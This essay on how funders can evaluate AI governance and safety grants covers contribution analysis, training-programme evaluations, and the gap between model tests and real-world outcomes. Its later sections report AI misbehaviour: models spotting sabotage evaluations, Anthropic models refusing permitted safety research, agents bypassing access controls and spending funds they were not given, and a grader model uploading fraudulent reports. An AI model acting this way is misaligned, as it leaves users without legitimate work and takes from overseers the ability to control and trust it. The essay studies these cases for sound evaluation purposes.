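The evaluator first chooses a manageable question, which for the invented grant could be whether the report influenced the inspection clause in the bill. The evaluator then sets out the theory of change, its assumptions and the rival explanations. The assumptions are that committee staff saw the report before they drafted the clause, found it useful and had a sponsor willing to adopt it. One rival explanation is that staff had already written the clause or took it from another think tank. A serious security breach might also have forced legislators to act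 regardless of what anyone had published, or a large developer might have asked for inspections because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

The third step is to gather existing evidence, especially anything dated. If the report recommends an inspection within 45 days of a model's release and the first draft of the bill has the same unusual deadline, that is much better evidence of the report's influence than a general resemblance. But if a draft from before the report came out also has the deadline, the report can't be its source unless staff had seen an early copy.

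The evaluator then writes up the case that the report contributed and identifies where a sceptic would attack it. The fifth step is to collect more evidence on those points. Lewars has found it surprisingly effective to ring congressional staff and ask how influential a group was. Staff may be polite about a group they expect to work with again, so it would be sensible to ring the bill's opponents too, and to ask everyone where the clause came from before mentioning the report. Finally, the evaluator revises the account and collects more evidence if it is still weak.

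Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that a programme contributed to the expected results if its theory of change is plausible, it did what it planned, those results followed, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. If the bill dies in committee, the same evidence can help distinguish implementation failure (staff never received the report) from theory failure (they read it and disagreed).

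The method doesn't give the report a percentage of the credit, because the effects of causes that work together often can't be divided into shares. Suppose the clause needed both the report and a lobbying campaign to pass. Each funder could truthfully say that the clause depended on its grant, so adding up their claims would give 200 per cent of the credit. If two think tanks had instead published equally good reports and staff needed only one, removing either report would have changed nothing, and the total would be zero. A funder could still split the credit by an agreed formula, but the choice of formula would be an accounting decision.

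The evidence can change the funder's guess about what would have happened without the grant. If the clause was missing from every draft until the report appeared, and staff on both sides name the report unprompted, the funder has reason to lower its 15 per cent estimate that the clause would have been included anyway. It shouldn't lower the estimate to zero, since staff might have found a similar idea elsewhere a month later.

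The best evidence may also have to stay private. Future Matters points out that publicly claiming credit can damage a policy group's most important relationships. A senator who sponsored a clause, for example, may dislike a think tank saying publicly that it wrote the clause. A funder can ask to see the relevant emails in confidence, but other donors will have to rely on the funder's account of them.

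### One think tank's year

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an idea of what a funder can learn from a well-run organisation's public account. GovAI is a London-based research group that also trains people for careers in AI governance. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Here are its main items, sorted by their place in a logic model:

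| What GovAI reports for 2025 | Component | What a funder would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| $11.9 million spent; 40 full-time staff at year's end | Inputs | What a smaller budget would have achieved |
| 28 papers and reports; 8 other pieces | Outputs | Who used them, and for which decisions |
| Seminars and receptions in London and Paris | Activities | Whether anyone who came acted differently |
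| 81 fellows on three-month placements | Outputs | What they would have done otherwise |
| 16 people finished a part-time policy course; 90 per cent of survey respondents would strongly recommend it | Output and a satisfaction score | Whether they used it at work |
| Feedback to AI companies on their safety frameworks | Activity | Which passages changed |
| A vice-chair's role in drafting the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models | Activity | Which provisions owe something to it |
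| More requests for expert input from companies and governments | Possibly an early outcome | How many, and what came of them |
| About 60 per cent of alumni in longer-term AI governance roles a year later | Outcome | How similar people fared without the fellowship |

GovAI candidly lists its publications in a chapter called "Outputs", and it has no chapter for outcomes. The counts are also slightly imprecise. One title on AI benefit sharing appears in both publication lists, and the director's introduction gives 74 fellows while a later page gives 81.

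The EU code looks like the best candidate for a contribution analysis. It describes how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act, and Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, helped to lead the drafting. That gave him unusual access to a text that companies would have to take seriously, but his role alone doesn't show whether the code would have been weaker with someone else in it. To investigate this, an evaluator could compare successive drafts with GovAI's earlier papers and interview the other people involved.

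The 60 per cent is the clearest outcome in the report, but the report omits the number of alumni it is based on. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for every place. People selected from such a large pool would often have done well without the fellowship. Getting a job also doesn't guarantee influence. Lewars recalls an organisation reporting that someone it had placed wrote the memo on an AI safety decision that went to the National Security Council. About a week before the organisation reported this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it advised.

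GovAI's numerical aims for 2026 are also mostly inputs and outputs, including a research team 25 to 50 per cent larger, around 100 fellows and 18 to 20 visiting scholars. Funders may well receive more information privately. A new database of what GovAI's alumni went on to do may be the most useful item for a future evaluation. GovAI plans to use it to improve selection and career support.

### Evaluations of training programmes

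Published evaluations of individual AI governance grants are hard to find. Training programmes have more published evidence, partly because anyone can look up where a former fellow works. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), checked what 17 training programmes had published. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. None of the 17 had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost per outcome.

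BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and had raised $35 million, advertised that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so participants whose careers advanced afterwards may not have needed it.

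MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort, has published some of the most detailed figures, though they mostly concern technical research. In an alumni survey from about 2024, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Ten per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. The response rate was 46 per cent. "Possibly" is also very weak evidence that the programme made a difference, and Thomas-Walters objects to counting it together with "probably".

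*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked scholars more directly what they might have done that winter without the programme. They could pick several answers, and 24 per cent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 21 per cent work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 per cent independent alignment research with a mentor. So at least roughly a quarter might have done similar research anyway, though many of them without the mentor that MATS provided. A survey from late 2025 has 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyses the results, warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate.

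Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the applicants a programme only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Programmes already score their applicants, and someone one point below the cutoff is probably much like someone one point above it. As a hypothetical example, if 60 per cent of those just above the cutoff and 50 per cent of those just below it were working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme's effect near the cutoff would be about 10 percentage points, whatever its overall placement rate. With enough applicants near the cutoff, evaluators can use a more exact version called regression discontinuity, which estimates the jump in outcomes at the cutoff itself.

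But cohorts are small. Even the simple comparison would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a 10-point difference reliably, so programmes would have to pool their data. They would also need a lawful basis for reusing old application scores, and ideally fresh consent.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, raised the separate problem that a study of borderline applicants wouldn't measure the programme's effect on its best participants. The commenter expects the best three out of 15 to matter more than the other 12 combined. That seems right, so a disappointing result at the cutoff wouldn't prove the whole programme useless, but it would still be a good reason not to pay for a larger cohort.

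Ryan Kidd of MATS had other objections, mainly to a suggestion that MATS choose among its strongest applicants by lottery. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that he thinks very capable AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters replied that her design needs no lottery because it uses cohorts that have already finished. She also recommended publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the data, which would make it harder for a programme to run the study privately and release only favourable results.

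According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but published none of them. The audit therefore shows only that outsiders can't check the evidence of impact, not that funders give without any. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

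Even a good comparison group wouldn't show whom the employer would have hired without the programme. If a fellow gets a job at a safety organisation that would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the programme has changed who holds the job without adding a researcher, though it may still have saved the employer time in finding a strong candidate. To find out, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, and Thomas-Walters found no published answer from any of the 17 programmes. The closest she found was a note from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired.

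## Why papers and model tests do not show effects in the world

A training programme can at least look up where its former fellows work. Technical safety grants, which pay for research on AI models themselves, usually end with a paper and some test results, which are both outputs. To find out whether the research made AI less harmful, a funder has to check whether the companies that build the models used it, and then how that affected the people who use the models.

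### From an experiment to less harm

Suppose a funder gives a research team $2 million to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files or buying things online) less likely to do things their users haven't authorised. The team develops a new training method and tries it in a simulated office, where unauthorised actions fall from 10 per cent of tasks to 1 per cent. Here is the results chain for this invented grant:

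| Component | The invented grant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $2 million, partly for computing power | Too little computing power to work on realistic models |
| Activities | Experiments with the training method | The method doesn't work |
| Outputs | A paper and a good test result | Other teams can't reproduce the result |
| Short-term outcome | A developer adopts the method | No developer does, or one would have done the same anyway |
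| Long-term outcome | Agents in public use take fewer unauthorised actions | Agents behave differently outside the test |
| Impact | Fewer people lose data or money | The harm moves elsewhere |

The test result is only halfway down the table. A good result makes the later steps more likely, since a developer has little reason to adopt a method that failed its test, but each later step can still fail.

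Developers may not adopt a safety method, because safety methods have drawbacks. An agent that asks permission every few minutes is annoying, and its developer may lose customers. A high citation count is poor evidence of adoption, since researchers can cite a paper whose method no company uses. Even if a developer adopts the method, its own safety staff may have been working on something similar, and they can study unreleased models that outsiders never see. The grant may then have brought the method forward by a few months, which still has some value.

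Harm can also shift from one place to another. A developer that trusts its agents more might give them access to customers' bank accounts. The agents might then make fewer mistakes, but more expensive ones. Something similar seems to have happened with AI in software development. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers still showed gains from AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A study that timed only the writing of code would have missed these increases.

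### Orders of effect

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI by how far they are from the model. First-order effects concern the system's immediate responses, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of using the system, including changes in people's behaviour. Third-order effects are broader changes from AI's role in society. The boundary between the last two is blurred because the paper's summary also counts cultural and economic changes as second-order.

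They then match four approaches to the effects that each can measure:

| Approach | Effects | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking (standard tasks with a score) | First-order | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First- and second-order | Do its summaries provide value for users? |
| Verification and validation (checks against specifications or claims) | First- and second-order | Does it classify material as the vendor claims? |
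| Programme evaluation | Second- and third-order | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? |

The simulated office belongs near the top of this table. A drop in the number of people who lose their data belongs in the bottom row, and running the simulation more times won't show whether that has happened. Schwartz and colleagues think the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they leave out what people do with a model's responses.

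Their remedy begins with a theory of change. Evaluators and the people with a stake in the system would agree on the problem and the goals, then set out the evaluation's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. They would also estimate what might happen without the evaluation. This theory covers how the evaluation will help, so a funder would still need a separate theory of how the safety method will help. The proposal takes up only three sentences of the paper.

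Field tests would come next, with hundreds or thousands of people using a system over days or weeks. Researchers would randomly assign them to different conditions and record both what they do and what the model produces. Red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a system fail, would look for problems that ordinary use might not reveal.

*Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that field tests predict harm better than benchmarks do, or that evaluations improve when they start from a theory of change. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people see such work as slow and expensive, that nobody has built the infrastructure for it, and that feedback from thousands of users doesn't automatically support conclusions about democracy or the economy. Their narrower point, that measuring a model's responses can't establish what happens to its users,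 is convincing without an experiment.

A few researchers have started to apply theories of change. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit for AI projects already in use. Outside auditors interview people about a project and record its theory of change and its social, environmental and economic effects. Interviews can bring out assumptions that a benchmark would miss, but people who believe in a project may overstate what it has achieved.

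### What gets measured

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. Scores ran from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the result properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside ones 2.64. Part of this difference probably arises because the team found the outside studies by searching for each subject by name.

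The team also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A safety method that meets none of these conditions may therefore fail at the adoption step because it doesn't interest a company, even if it works.

The study measured how much developers and outsiders disclosed, not whether their methods were sound. It also left out effects on people and society, such as inequality or loss of trust, because those depend on how people use a model. So even the largest survey of "social impact" evaluations mostly covers the properties of models and the costs of building them.

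The word "impact" can mislead in the same way in a benchmark's title. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), tested ten models on 809 measures of whether they support or undermine people's wellbeing. The models promoted desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. But an AI model played the user in all 48,540 conversations, and another AI model marked them. Human experts agreed with the marking in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, which supports the scores as a measure of what the models did. The tests did not measure changes in anyone's wellbeing, so a funder should classify the result as an output.

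Studies of systems in use are rarer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of such systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. One unpublished audit found that a system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks was in practice detecting poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in recommending that funders require them. The requirement is still sensible for a funder that pays for the system itself.

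### What a simulated laboratory can support

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published an unusually careful model test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research if a developer used them as research assistants. It covered three models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, all from 2025. Another AI model played the human colleagues and made up the software tools' results. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model was working alone, and whether the work would change the model itself.

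Human reviewers confirmed no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but the reviewers checked a subset and judged all of those false alarms. This is some evidence that the four models wouldn't sabotage research in situations like these.

The test is weaker evidence about real laboratories, because the models could tell that something was odd. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model could distinguish the simulation from real work only 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. On the sabotage scenarios, models asked to spot the test did so much more reliably, often because the stakes were so high. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7 per cent of cases, or 17.1 per cent when it reasoned before answering. A model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught could have passed.

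Another finding did carry over to real work. Two of the Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research in the simulation, such as work to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. One of those models then twice refused to help Souly and colleagues with their own research. In one case it agreed to help after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. Two anecdotes don't establish a rate, but funders should look for this kind of link between a test and the world.

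Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If testers run 3,000 independent tasks and see no sabotage, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because the usual 95 per cent upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks. A company whose agents carry out a million such tasks a day could then have about 1,000 cases of sabotage a day.

Results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evaluation gap". In one study it describes, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with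 strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. The report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so the gap may widen as they improve.

### A trial that measured an outcome

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has shown how to measure an effect on users directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. They then measured how long each task took. Earlier field studies had used measures like lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

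The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. An earlier laboratory study had found a 56 per cent speed-up on one simple program. A funder who relied on that figure, or on the programmers' own impressions, would have wrongly concluded that AI sped this group up.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) reported a second trial in February, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten people from the original study, and 4 per cent less for the newcomers, although both uncertainty ranges included a small slowdown. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they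 didn't want to do without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

Direct measurement therefore has problems too. The first trial produced a clear result, but only for one kind of programmer using the tools of early 2025. Within a year, the tools had changed so much that METR couldn't cleanly repeat the trial.

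A similar trial could still test the invented grant. A developer could give agents trained with the new method to a random half of its users and count unauthorised actions in both groups. This would show whether adoption changes behaviour in real use, but only the developer could run the trial, and it might not publish a disappointing result. The best time for a funder or research team to ask for the trial is before the developer adopts the method everywhere, because afterwards there is no comparison group.

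### Why funders still need model tests

Model tests are fast and cheap enough to repeat on every new version of a model. Researchers can also change one detail at a time, as the UK institute did, which is much harder in a real company. Above all, they can run the tests before anyone gets hurt. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues make this argument for ImpactBench, since most evidence about AI's effects on people comes after the harm or benefit.

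For rare catastrophes, outcome data may not arrive in time. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 82 per cent without the measure and 90 per cent with it. A funder would therefore learn almost nothing from a disaster-free decade about whether the measure worked, even though it had halved the risk. Funders face the same dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe for governments, which can act early on weak evidence and perhaps adopt useless rules, or wait for better evidence and leave people exposed.

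Developers also learn more when a model fails a test than when it passes. If a model sabotages research in a simulation, they know about a behaviour they need to take seriously, even if it turns out to be rare in practice. If it behaves well, it might be safe, or it might have recognised the test. So a grant that produces a test that can catch bad behaviour can be valuable even when nobody can measure the grant's impact. The funder should still ask who will run the test and what they will do if a model fails.

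### Counting incidents

Reports of AI systems misbehaving seem like a natural way to check the later steps. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for such cases. The page listed 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a purchase with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

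These cases show that the behaviour in the invented grant is a real problem, and they give researchers details to work with. But the number 19 is close to useless for measuring whether the problem is getting better or worse. Most of the incidents date from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public, so a count by publication date would have shown a surge of misbehaviour in the autumn.

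Disclosure also depended on outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the company published six cases on 16 September, all of which arose while it was training or testing models. Incident counts also depend on the unit chosen, since the wiki episode could count as one incident or as 17,000.

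The amount of use matters just as much. In this invented example, a developer adopts the new training method between two periods:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 1 million | 4 million |
| Chance of a serious unauthorised action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share the developer detects | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those it publishes | 50% | 100% |
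| Published incidents | 5 | 80 |

The method has halved the risk per task, but people use the agents four times as much, so actual incidents have doubled from 100 to 200. The published count is 16 times higher. With the same growth in use but without the method, there would have been 400 incidents, so the grant helped even though total harm went up.

Real detection rates are changing too. Forlini reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and model testing, so it will probably find cases it would previously have missed. OpenAI has also cut models off from the live internet during this work, which should prevent some cases. If next year's count differs from this year's, outsiders won't know which change was responsible. The automated checks can also fail. In the most recent of the 19 cases, a model OpenAI used as a grader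 tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Independent databases do not depend on developers choosing to publish, but they do depend on press coverage. One entry, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation of why the case counts as an incident. It concerns harm to actual users, whereas OpenAI's September cases came from training and testing, so adding the two lists together would mix different kinds of case. A failure at a small firm that nobody publicises may appear on neither list.

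A more useful indicator would be the number of serious incidents per million tasks, grouped by the date the incidents happened. Whenever a developer improved its monitoring, it could run the new version over stored records from earlier months, so that incidents in both periods had the same chance of being detected. Funders would need developers to share the number of tasks as well as the incidents.

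Even the incident rate would be a better guide to everyday harm than to catastrophe. Small incidents are a useful warning of large ones if they share causes, as they might when an agent ignores access controls to help it finish a task. But if a model misbehaves only when it expects to escape detection, the incident rate might not change until the model does something serious.
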